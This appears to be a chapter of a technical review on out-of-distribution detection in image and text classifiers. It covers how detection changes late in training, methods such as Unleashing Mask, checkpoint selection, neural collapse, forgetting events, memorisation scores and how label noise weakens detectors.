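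| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Late in training, a network often classifies nearly every training example correctly, so larger logits reduce the loss on almost all of them. The loss never quite reaches zero, so there is always some pressure on the logits to grow. Weight decay counteracts this by penalising large weights.

The model gets some new inputs wrong, so the growth eventually raises the average loss on new data. If 92% of inputs behave like the third column and 8% like the fourth, the average loss falls from 0.49 to 0.30, then rises to 0.34. The test loss can therefore rise between two checkpoints that give identical answers.

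The logits of OOD inputs grow too, but this doesn't necessarily hurt detection. If training doubled every input's logits, every maximum logit would double and the AUROC of the maximum logit score would stay the same. The AUROC can fall only if some OOD scores rise relative to ID scores. Suppose three ID inputs have maximum logits of 6, 8 and 10, and two OOD inputs have 3 and 5, which gives an AUROC of 1. If the ID values later become 12, 15 and 16 and the OOD values become 8 and 13, the OOD input at 13 scores higher than the ID input at 12. One of the six ID-OOD pairs is then in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 0.83.

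Doubling the logits can change how energy and confidence rank inputs, because it is the same as halving the temperature. For example, logits of (9, 8.8, 1) and (9.3, 0, 0) have energy scores of 9.6 and 9.3, but after doubling, the scores are 18.5 and 18.6, so the second input ranks higher. If the AUROC of energy falls while that of the maximum logit doesn't change, this reordering may be the cause.

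Because of this growth, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs at one checkpoint will accept a different share at the next, so the builder must set a new one for each checkpoint. Late checkpoints are also more likely to have the fault described earlier, in which many confidences round to exactly 1.

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes the incentive to make the logits larger by training with a constant norm (length) for the logit vector. The loss uses c · f / ‖f‖ in place of the logits f, where c is a fixed number. All three rows of the table would now have the same loss because their logit vectors point in the same direction. The network can reduce the loss only by changing that direction, which means changing the relative sizes of the logits. However, LogitNorm doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will get different directions from familiar ones.

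### A middle stage that detects better

The claim that a network can be a better detector partway through training comes from Zhu, Li and colleagues' *Unleashing Mask* (ICML 2023). They trained a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and tracked the FPR95 (the share of OOD inputs accepted) of its energy score on three OOD datasets. Detection improved until about epoch 60 and then got worse, but this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense, because the loss on test images was still falling.

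After epoch 60, the network became more confident on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and their energy scores overlapped more. Zhu and colleagues also found that some earlier checkpoints beat the final one with four learning-rate schedules, with a WideResNet, and on CIFAR-100.

They attribute the decline to atypical samples, which are training images unlike most of their class. The images the network still got wrong at epoch 60 lay close to the boundaries between classes, and many looked unusual. On this account, learning to be confident about atypical samples also made the network more confident about unfamiliar images.

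To test this, Zhu and colleagues started from the epoch-60 network and fine-tuned it on small sets of either typical or atypical training images. In the smallest CIFAR-10 sets, which had 200 images each, the network had classified all of the typical images correctly but only 3.5% of the atypical ones. Across two architectures, two datasets and three set sizes, FPR95 was lower after fine-tuning on typical images than on atypical ones in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

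This supports the explanation, but part of the difference may come from how far the weights moved, regardless of what the images looked like. The typical images already had low losses, so they produced small gradients and probably changed the network less. Fine-tuning on so few images also made detection worse. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet's FPR95 was above 52% after fine-tuning on either kind of set, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary final network.

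Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the benefit of forgetting. The proof assumes that features are Gaussian and that their method brings a "virtual" set of outliers closer to the real ones, so the theorem is more a restatement of their hypothesis than a test of it.

### Forgetting with a damaged copy

The method in the paper, Unleashing Mask, tries to return a finished network to something like its middle stage, using only ID data:

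1. Copy the network and switch off a small random share of the weights in each layer, roughly 0.5% to 3%.
2. Run training images through the damaged copy and record the average loss, ℓ̂. Atypical images should be the first to go wrong, because the network's answers on them depend more delicately on its exact weights.
3. Fine-tune the undamaged network to minimise |ℓ − ℓ̂| + ℓ̂, where ℓ is its current average loss.

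Suppose ℓ̂ is 0.6 and the finished network's loss is 0.1. The objective is then 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1, and it falls to 0.6 if the network's loss rises to 0.6. Training therefore raises the loss until it reaches ℓ̂, and lowers it whenever it goes above ℓ̂. The formula has the same form as "flooding", which Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2020, but using a damaged copy of the network to choose ℓ̂ is new.

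Reversed training doesn't need a list of atypical images, because the gradient is largest for images where the network assigns the lowest probability to the correct class. If that probability is p_y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p_y, which is 0.001 when p_y is 0.999 and 0.4 when p_y is 0.6.

Raising the loss can make the classifier less accurate, so a second version leaves the weights alone and learns which of them to switch off. The pruned network supplies the OOD score and the original supplies the answer. These are the results for a DenseNet-101 with the energy score, averaged over six OOD datasets:

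| Training data | Version | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 0.921 | 42.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | fine-tuned to forget | 0.937 | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | pruned to forget | 0.940 | 30.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | original | 0.763 | 78.5% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | fine-tuned to forget | 0.762 | 74.1% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | pruned to forget | 0.756 | 72.2% | 74.9% |

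On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell but AUROC did not rise, so the method improved detection at the one threshold FPR95 uses and worsened it at others. With a WideResNet, both measures improved on CIFAR-100, but fine-tuning cut the network's accuracy from 75.0% to 59.1%.

The averages also hide that fine-tuning to forget helped on far-OOD data but not on near-OOD data. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 41.6% on textures and from 59.1% to 46.3% on iNaturalist photographs. On CIFAR-100 images, the near-OOD test, FPR95 stayed at 54.6% and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.890 to 0.883. For the CIFAR-100 network, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD data, FPR95 rose from 82.2% to 89.6% and AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.661. A network that forgets its unusual training images may lose some of the detail it needs to recognise a slightly different class.

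The method also worked on a pretrained ImageNet ResNet-50, where fine-tuning cut the energy score's average FPR95 from 57.5% to 47.3%. Pruning only reduced the average to 55.0%, and it raised FPR95 on textures from 49.6% to 64.1%.

### What ordinary regularisation can do

In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues compared stopping at the checkpoint with the best accuracy with changing the weight decay, ordinarily 0.0001, and with their own method. Early stopping did not recover the better detector.

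| CIFAR-10 network | DenseNet-101 FPR95 | WideResNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final checkpoint | 38.3% | 58.5% |
| Checkpoint with the best accuracy | 37.8% | 67.6% |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | 47.4% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned to forget | 33.7% | 40.4% |
| Pruned to forget | 36.1% | 50.2% |

Weight decay of 0.001 raised accuracy on both networks, but it improved detection on the WideResNet and harmed it on the DenseNet. On the WideResNet, it helped detection nearly as much as pruning did and raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. If a detector gets worse late in training, it therefore makes sense to try a few ordinary settings before adopting a special method. More weight decay can't be recommended in general, though, because of the DenseNet result.

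### Good checkpoints and lucky ones

The best checkpoint in a run is always at least as good as the last one, so finding a better earlier checkpoint is weak evidence of a trend. Measurement error also makes the best of many checkpoints look better than it is, just as it does when picking the best of 21 scores.

Detection performance fluctuates a lot between checkpoints. *Average of Pruning* (2023) reports that AUROC varies sharply in the final stage of training, so a neighbouring checkpoint may be much better or worse than the final one. Small random changes to the final weights had similar effects, and averaging the weights of several models made detection steadier. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) tested detectors at every tenth epoch and found that small changes in the network could affect detection significantly while accuracy and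 loss barely changed.

This doesn't explain away the CIFAR-10 findings, because Zhu and colleagues repeated their runs and the decline after epoch 60 lasted for much of the remaining training. But it does mean that a peak at epoch 60 in a single run is a poor reason to stop every future run there.

### Longer fine-tuning of text classifiers

In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) found a similar decline in text classifiers. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on four datasets of film reviews, newsgroup posts and questions, using three random seeds. They saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps.

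Detection got worse with longer training, although the models had converged after 3,000 steps and the validation loss had not risen even by 20,000. This happened for confidence, energy and the paper's own score, TRUSTED, which averages an input's features over all layers and measures how central the result is among the training features of the predicted class. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance also got worse on BERT and DistilBERT. On RoBERTa it did not, and the distance overtook TRUSTED after 10,000 steps, so which score is best can depend on the checkpoint.

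The false positive rate worsened more than AUROC did. Colombo and colleagues fix the share of OOD texts that the detector must catch, then measure the share of ID texts it wrongly flags. Either version of FPR95 is more sensitive than AUROC when a detector is good. Suppose ID and OOD scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the gap between their means shrinks from 3 to 2.5, AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.961, while FPR95 rises from 9% to 20%.

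Colombo and colleagues recommend early stopping, but the usual criterion, validation loss, would not have worked here because it did not show that detection was getting worse. A developer would have to stop after a fixed number of steps or measure detection directly.

Some detectors need longer training. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) uses the likelihood from a diffusion model to judge whether another model's scientific predictions are reliable. Over 500 epochs of training, the likelihood became more closely related to the prediction error. Longer training helped because the diffusion model trains on the quantity that later serves as the score, whereas a classifier trains only to separate its known classes and is useful as a detector only as a side effect. Even for generative models, more training isn't always better, as the face models described earlier showed.

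### Neural collapse

Late training also changes the shape of the feature space. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described a pattern called neural collapse, which has four parts:

1. The features of each class shrink towards the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, spread out until they are all equally long and equally far apart.
3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
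4. The classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

With three classes, the features end up near the corners of an equilateral triangle. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), signs of this arrangement appear before the training error reaches zero and strengthen afterwards.

Collapse could help or harm detection, depending on how the features of OOD inputs move. Suppose an OOD input's features lie 2 units from a class average, and the standard deviation of the class shrinks from 1 to 0.1. If the OOD features stay where they are, they are now 20 standard deviations away and easy to detect. If they move to 0.2 units from the average, they are still 2 standard deviations away and no easier to detect than before.

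Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse helps. They built networks with two parts and trained them on 100 ImageNet classes. The first part, the encoder, has a loss term that keeps its features spread out. The second, the projector, has fixed weights designed to make the features collapse. They measured the spread within classes by a number called NC1, which is lower when collapse is stronger, and tested the energy score on eight OOD datasets:

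| Network | NC1, encoder → projector | FPR95, encoder → projector |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 → 0.39 | 87.6% → 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 → 0.34 | 86.2% → 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 → 2.75 | 90.9% → 83.2% |

Detection was better in the more collapsed part of every network, but the less collapsed features were better for learning new classes. In the VGG17, a small classifier trained on the encoder's features misclassified 42% of images from the new datasets, compared with 66% for one trained on the projector's features.

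Two of their other results don't fit this pattern. An ordinary ViT-Tiny had stronger collapse than the redesigned one (NC1 of 2.47 compared with 2.75) but a worse FPR95 (90.2% compared with 83.2%). A VGG17 with a one-layer projector had slightly stronger collapse than the two-layer version in the table but a worse FPR95 (87.4% compared with 65.1%). So NC1 alone doesn't determine how well a network detects out-of-distribution inputs. Harun and colleagues compared layers and designs after 100 epochs of training, so their results don't show whether a given network becomes a better detector as it collapses.

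Other researchers see collapse as the problem. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) says it causes detectors to miss very simple images. Collapse concentrates the features' variance in a few directions that separate the known classes, which leaves little room to represent anything else. The proposed remedy treats those directions separately from the rest. Harun and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Haas, Yolland and Rabus for the view that collapse improves the separation of ID and OOD inputs, while Yang, Kar and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that features close to collapse harm that separation. Both groups say the paper found a benefit from normalising the features.

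Some scores rely on collapse. NCI (Yang, Kar and colleagues) subtracts the overall average from an input's features, measures how well the result lines up with the weights of the predicted class, and adds a term for the features' length. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the geometry of collapse in networks trained past the point where the loss converges. An early checkpoint that suits the energy score could be a poor choice for either NCI or NECO, so the builder should compare checkpoints using the score that the detector will use.

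### Double descent

Test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. It is best known as an effect of model size, but *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Nakkiran and colleagues also found it during training. If detection behaved the same way, a decline after epoch 60 might reverse in a longer run.

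In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether post-hoc detection shows double descent as models get larger. Their theory covers two-class classifiers fitted by least squares to Gaussian data. In that setting, their measure of risk on OOD inputs becomes infinite when the number of parameters equals the number of training samples.

An example shows why the equal case is dangerous. Suppose there is one training sample, with feature 0.01 and target 1. A model with one weight needs a weight of 100 to fit it, so its output for an unfamiliar input with feature 3 is 300. If we add a second feature, equal to 1 for the training sample and 0 for the unfamiliar input, the smallest weights that fit the sample are about 0.01 and 1, and the output for the unfamiliar input drops to about 0.03.

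This result concerns the size of a simple model, so it offers little guidance on when to stop training a deep network. People training models may never encounter double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, and lists early stopping among the likely reasons. Test loss didn't show double descent in the CIFAR-10 runs of Zhu and colleagues either. Extending one run well past its usual end is an easy way to find out whether detection recovers.

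### Choosing a checkpoint

The evidence for a late decline is reasonably good for output scores on far-OOD inputs and on text, and poor for near-OOD images. Whether it affects a particular classifier is easy to measure:

1. Before training, set aside labelled ID data, at least one near-OOD and one far-OOD set for choosing the checkpoint, and different OOD sets for the final test.
2. Save a checkpoint every few epochs. For feature scores, recompute the class averages or stored features each time.
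3. At each checkpoint, record the accuracy, the full distributions of ID and OOD scores, and the AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD set.
4. Repeat the run with another seed or two, and average each measure over neighbouring checkpoints.
5. Choose by a rule fixed in advance, such as the lowest FPR95 among checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best accuracy.
6. Set the threshold for the chosen checkpoint on ID data that played no part in the choice, then run the final test once.

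Zhu and colleagues followed the principle in step 1 when they chose what share of weights to switch off. They used images of house numbers as the validation outliers and kept them out of the six OOD sets in their main results.

Raw score distributions are hard to compare across checkpoints because the logits grow during training. Replacing each OOD score with the share of ID inputs that score below it makes the comparison easier. If the median OOD input scores higher than 4% of ID inputs at epoch 60 and 9% at epoch 100, the detector has become worse at ranking typical OOD inputs, regardless of how much the logits have grown. The average of these shares is one minus the AUROC.

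With invented numbers, the log might look like this:

| Epoch | Accuracy | AUROC, near-OOD | FPR95, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90.1% | 0.86 | 61% | 0.92 | 38% |
| 60 | 92.6% | 0.88 | 56% | 0.94 | 31% |
| 80 | 93.7% | 0.88 | 55% | 0.93 | 36% |
| 100 | 94.0% | 0.88 | 56% | 0.92 | 43% |

The rule in step 5 selects epoch 80. Epoch 60 detects far-OOD inputs best, but it is probably the wrong choice if such inputs are rare. Among 10,000 inputs of which 1% are far-OOD, it would catch 12 more far-OOD inputs than epoch 100 but mislabel about 139 more of the familiar ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and we ignore mislabelled inputs that the detector rejects anyway, epoch 60 is better only when more than about 10% of inputs are far-OOD. By the same calculation, fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 DenseNet to forget would be worthwhile only if about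 70% or more of inputs were OOD.

A system that has enough compute for two passes per input can avoid this trade-off by using the final checkpoint for the answer and an earlier one for the OOD score. This suits the detection of new classes. To catch wrong answers, the score should come from the network that gives the answers, and the builder can choose the checkpoint by AUGRC on labelled data without outliers.

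Without realistic outliers, there is no reliable way to tell whether detection was better partway through training. A sensible default is then to keep the most accurate checkpoint, or an average of the weights from the last few checkpoints if it is about as accurate.

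## Why some samples stay hard after training has converged

Even the most accurate checkpoint gets some inputs wrong, and more training often doesn't help. Once the training loss and accuracy have almost stopped changing, there are three kinds of hard sample left:

1. Training samples that the network never learns, or keeps learning and forgetting.
2. Training samples that the network gets right only because it has memorised their labels.
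3. Test samples that the network gets wrong, or is unsure about, every time someone trains it again.

Memorised samples can have as low a training loss as any other sample, so they are easy to overlook, and finding them requires training a model without them.

### Following one sample through training

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced a count of forgetting events for each training sample. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies the sample correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. If aₜ is 1 when the network classifies the sample correctly at check t and 0 when it doesn't, the count is Σ max(0, aₜ − aₜ₊₁).

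Here is one sample in a two-class problem, with invented probabilities. The margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the largest other logit.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the label | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Margin | −1.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

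The network first learns the sample at epoch 3 and forgets it at epochs 4 and 7, which makes two forgetting events. It retains the sample in five of the seven epochs after epoch 3.

The number of forgetting events can mislead on its own, because it is zero both for a sample the network learns and retains (0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1) and for one it never learns (ten zeros). Toneva and colleagues therefore call a sample "unforgettable" only if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again, and they rank never-learned samples as the most forgotten. By this definition, 91.7% of MNIST's training images were unforgettable in all five of their runs, compared with 31.3% of CIFAR-10's.

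*Dataset Cartography* (2020) uses the probability of the labelled class, p(y), instead of a yes-or-no record. Over E epochs, its mean and variability are:

μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ(y) and σ = √((1/E) Σ (pₑ(y) − μ)²)

The sample above has a μ of 0.60 and a σ of 0.24. Samples with a high μ and a low σ are easy to learn, those with a high σ are ambiguous, and those with a low μ and a low σ are hard to learn. On four datasets, the hard-to-learn samples often turned out to be data errors, while the ambiguous ones were useful for reaching high accuracy. (The method calls μ "confidence", but the labelled class need not be the one with the largest probability.)

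The area under the margin (AUM), from *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020), is the margin averaged over the epochs:

AUM = (1/E) Σ (f_y − max f_j over the other classes j)

The sample in the table has an AUM of 0.54. Suppose another sample is a dog labelled "cat". The correctly labelled dogs in the training set raise the dog logit on this image. Its margin might therefore be −4 for eight epochs and reach +1 only in the last two, when the network memorises the label. The AUM is then −3, even though the final network fits the sample. To choose a cut-off, the method adds fake samples that behave like mislabelled ones during training. Any real sample with an AUM as low as theirs is probably mislabelled.

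### Forgetting after a change of data

Networks tend to learn both mislabelled samples and rare ones late, so measures from a single training run often confuse the two. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, separate them by continuing the training on different data:

1. Divide the training set at random into halves A and B.
2. Train on A until the network gets all of it right. A sample's learning time is the first epoch from which the network always classifies it correctly, which is epoch 8 in the example.
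3. Continue training on B alone.
4. Record each A sample's second-split forgetting time, the first epoch of this second stage from which the network never classifies it correctly again.

A sample's forgetting time is the first epoch of the second stage from which the network always misclassifies it. Formally, it is min{t : bₛ = 0 for all s ≥ t}, where bₜ is 1 if the network classifies the sample correctly at epoch t and 0 otherwise.

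The network soon forgets the "cat" label on the mislabelled dog, because B contains many correctly labelled dogs. It forgets a rare sample more slowly, because little in B resembles it. It usually doesn't forget samples from a difficult but well-represented group, because B contains more samples from that group.

Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the samples wrong labels and measured how well each quantity identified them. The figures are AUROCs for separating wrong labels from correct ones:

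| Data | Learning time | Forgetting events | Mean probability of the label | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.377 | 0.965 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.580 | 0.947 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.931 |

The mean probability did about as well on both CIFAR datasets without a second stage. The second stage is more useful for deciding which samples are safe to remove. Many of the samples that the network learned last must have been valuable, because removing them lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy more than removing samples at random. Removing the samples that the network forgot first did less harm than random removal and improved accuracy when some labels were wrong.

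The AUROCs below 0.5 mean that mislabelled samples had fewer forgetting events than correctly labelled ones. This seems to contradict Toneva and colleagues, who changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels and found that the most forgotten samples were mislabelled. Maini and colleagues suggest that their networks learned many mislabelled samples so late that there was little time left to forget them. Longer training would allow more forgetting, which may explain the difference.

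The second stage also needs a suitable learning rate, because the network may forget nothing if the rate is very low and almost everything if it is very high. Maini and colleagues prove that a simplified linear model eventually forgets rare samples too, so the early epochs of the second stage are the most informative.

### The memorisation score

The memorisation score compares networks trained with a sample to networks trained without it. For sample i of training set S, it is:

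mem(i) = P(correct on i after training on S) − P(correct on i after training on S without i)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A score near 0 means the other samples are enough to predict the label, and a score near 1 means the network classifies the sample correctly only if that sample was in the training set.

Leaving out each sample in turn would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 include any given sample and 1,200 don't. If 97% of the first group and 22% of the second classify the sample correctly, its score is the difference, 0.75. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. The highest-scoring images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

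As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This found 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features had already placed most memorised images close to others of their class.

Memorisation could also affect OOD scores that use distances to training features. A memorised training image from a rare subgroup may have features typical of its class, while a new image from that subgroup does not. The detector could then reject the new image as OOD even though the training set contained a similar one.

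*Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (Liu, Lin and Jaggi, 2021) estimates memorization with only one training run. Each training sample has its own fixed mask, which switches off part of the network whenever that sample is used. The part that is switched off never trains on the sample, so it stands in for a network trained without it. The score is the difference in loss between that part and the rest of the network, which puts it on a different scale from Feldman and Zhang's. Masking every layer also changes the network, so the score may not describe an ordinary network exactly.

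### Why accurate classifiers memorise rare samples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a classifier may need to memorise rare samples to get close to the best possible accuracy, although textbooks usually treat memorising as the opposite of generalising.

The argument assumes data with a few common subgroups and a "long tail" of rare ones. Suppose there are 2,000 rare subgroups, each making up one in 10,000 inputs, and the training set has 10,000 samples. Together they make up 20% of future inputs. By chance, about 736 of the rare subgroups have exactly one training sample, 736 have none, and 528 have two or more.

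If the other subgroups don't help to classify a lone sample, its label is the only evidence about its subgroup. A network that ignores such labels will probably do badly on all 736 of these subgroups, which make up 7.4% of future inputs. During training, a lone sample from a real subgroup can look just like a mislabelled sample or an outlier, so the network can't benefit from the useful labels without also memorising useless ones.

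When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number at random.

They also looked for pairs in which a memorised training image made the network much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. On CIFAR-100, they found such a training image for 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these had only one. Removing these training images lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates, so part of the benefit comes from how people collected the dataset. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these showed similar objects in different photographs.

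*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts those results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory and argues that memorising rare features can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

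Memorising is much harder to justify when many labels are wrong. In the example, memorising each of the 736 useful samples lets the classifier get up to an extra 1/10,000 of future inputs right. If memorising a wrong label makes it get half that many similar inputs wrong, the losses cancel the gains when 1,472 labels are wrong, or about 15% of the training set.

Memorising also helps little if the data have no long tail. On MNIST, Feldman and Zhang found that memorised training samples significantly affected only 33 of the 10,000 test digits. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, reports that some memorised samples have no significant effect on any test sample. The theory also assumes that the network can't learn about a rare subgroup from other data, an assumption that may not hold after broad pretraining. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*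 says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

When the argument holds, limiting memorisation reduces accuracy most for rare subgroups. Feldman and Zhang warn that compressing a model or training it to protect privacy could have this effect.

### Does another run find the same hard samples?

A difficulty score is of limited use if it changes completely with the random seed. Daga and Ramu (2026, *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*) tested how much such scores change by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 and a small pretrained vision transformer on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. They used ten seeds with the same training images.

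Forgetting rates fitted to each sample's trace had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same network, so difficulty was partly reproducible. The correlation between the two networks was only 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds. A list of samples that are hard for one architecture is therefore a poor guide to which samples will be hard for another.

The fitted rate assumes that the network gradually loses a sample and doesn't recover it, but fewer than 1% of the traces looked like that. Daga and Ramu recommend simply counting forgetting events. These counts had similar correlations between seeds, from 0.37 to 0.56. The epoch in which a sample was first learned was more stable, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.72.

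Toneva and colleagues found a much higher correlation for forgetting counts, 0.89, when training from scratch. Their measure of correlation was different, and a few samples that are forgotten very often can raise it, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Anyone repeating this test should match samples by file name. In an earlier version of their analysis, Daga and Ramu matched samples by position in the training set, but the seed also changed which images the set contained. They therefore found correlations close to zero and wrongly concluded that difficulty was not reproducible.

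Daga and Ramu tried several ways of showing hard samples to the network more often, which might help if the same samples are hard in every run. The strongest made the most urgent sample 28 times as likely to come up as the least urgent. In 48 comparisons, which also covered showing easy samples first, no method differed detectably from uniform sampling. With three seeds per method, they could detect only differences of about four percentage points or more, so a smaller gain remains possible.

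Among samples that the network forgot at least once, the chance of relearning a forgotten sample by the next epoch was 47% to 70%. The network therefore relearns most of them within an epoch or two, which suggests that extra training on them is unnecessary.

### Test samples that stay hard

A single run can't show that a test sample is persistently hard. Suppose 1,000 samples each have a 10% chance of being misclassified in any run, independently of other runs. About 100 will be misclassified in the first run, but only about one will be misclassified in all of the first three.

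The pattern of answers over several runs gives a clue to the cause. Suppose five networks classify a test photograph labelled "wolf":

| Answers from the five networks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| all say "husky" with high confidence | the label is wrong, or this wolf looks like the huskies in the training set |
| "husky", "fox", "coyote", "husky", "wolf" | the training set has few wolves like this one |
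| all give about half the probability to "wolf" and half to "husky" | both labels fit, or the photograph lacks the detail needed to decide |
| three say "wolf" and two say "husky", all with modest confidence | the photograph lies near a boundary that moves between runs |

This also works for training samples if the networks used to evaluate a sample weren't trained on it. Networks can make the same mistake, so the patterns are only clues and someone still has to look at the sample.

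### Telling the causes apart

A wrong label is usually the easiest cause to confirm. Signs of one can include a low AUM, quick forgetting in the second stage, or a confident prediction of a different class by networks that weren't trained on the sample. A reviewer should then label the sample without seeing the old label or the network's prediction, since either could influence the decision.

When a sample has several valid labels, careful reviewers will disagree or choose more than one. For example, a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mug can stay hard to classify no matter how many desks the training set contains. A detector that uses OOD scores can also misclassify such images as unfamiliar.

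When a sample belongs to a rare subgroup, reviewers agree on its label, but a search of the training set finds few similar samples. The network typically learns such a sample late and doesn't forget it quickly in the second stage. Class size is not a reliable sign of rarity. In Daga and Ramu's retinal scans, the smallest class had about 19 training images, and the ResNet-18 never forgot 87.5% of them after learning them.

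Reviewers hesitate both when an input lacks detail and when several labels are valid, so these look much alike. Showing the reviewers a better version of the input, such as the original photograph before the system shrank it, can distinguish the two cases. If the reviewers then agree, the input lacked detail, but if they still disagree, more than one label may fit.

If reviewers agree on a sample's label from the same input the network gets, and the training set has plenty of similar samples, the sample probably stays hard because the features are too weak or the network's capacity is too small. Of the bird species Daga and Ramu used, the ResNet-18 forgot California gulls the most. California gulls closely resemble other species in the dataset, but Daga and Ramu didn't test whether this resemblance was the cause.

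The most direct test is to change one thing at a time and retrain. With invented error rates for four groups of hard test samples, the results might look like this:

| Cause | Now | More similar training samples | Stronger network | More detailed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 60% | 25% | 55% | 58% |
| Several valid labels | 50% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| Missing detail | 50% | 48% | 49% | 12% |
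| Weak features | 55% | 50% | 20% | 52% |

The "now" column should come from new runs, not from the runs used to select the samples. Otherwise, some samples that were wrong by chance will improve no matter what the builder changes. A sample can also have two causes, such as a blurred photograph of a rare breed.

### Wrong training labels weaken OOD detection

Wrong labels also affect the detector, even if every label used for testing is correct. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on correct and incorrect labels and tested 20 post-hoc scores on each. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10, with wrong labels that came from real annotators:

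| Score | No wrong labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| Energy | 0.913 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| KNN | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.886 |

Each figure is for the best of 18 classifiers, so it is optimistic. This may also explain why some scores improve when the share of wrong labels rises from 9% to 17%. Across all classifiers and scores, the median AUROC fell by more than 5% when only 9% of the labels were wrong.

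Part of the reason is that wrong training labels make the classifier misclassify more ID inputs, and confidence separates these poorly from OOD inputs, as the ResNet-50 tests showed. Here, the median AUROC of confidence for separating misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs was about 0.5, regardless of the classifier's accuracy, and most of the other scores did little better.

Scores based on feature distances or statistics generally performed best, probably because they depend less on the classifier's prediction. GRAM had the best overall results with the ResNet-18, but was often worse than chance with the other two architectures.

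Labels changed completely at random usually hurt detection more than annotators' real mistakes do at the same error rate. Real mistakes tend to fall on certain classes and images, so a network can learn to assign low confidence to those and keep its confidence high elsewhere.

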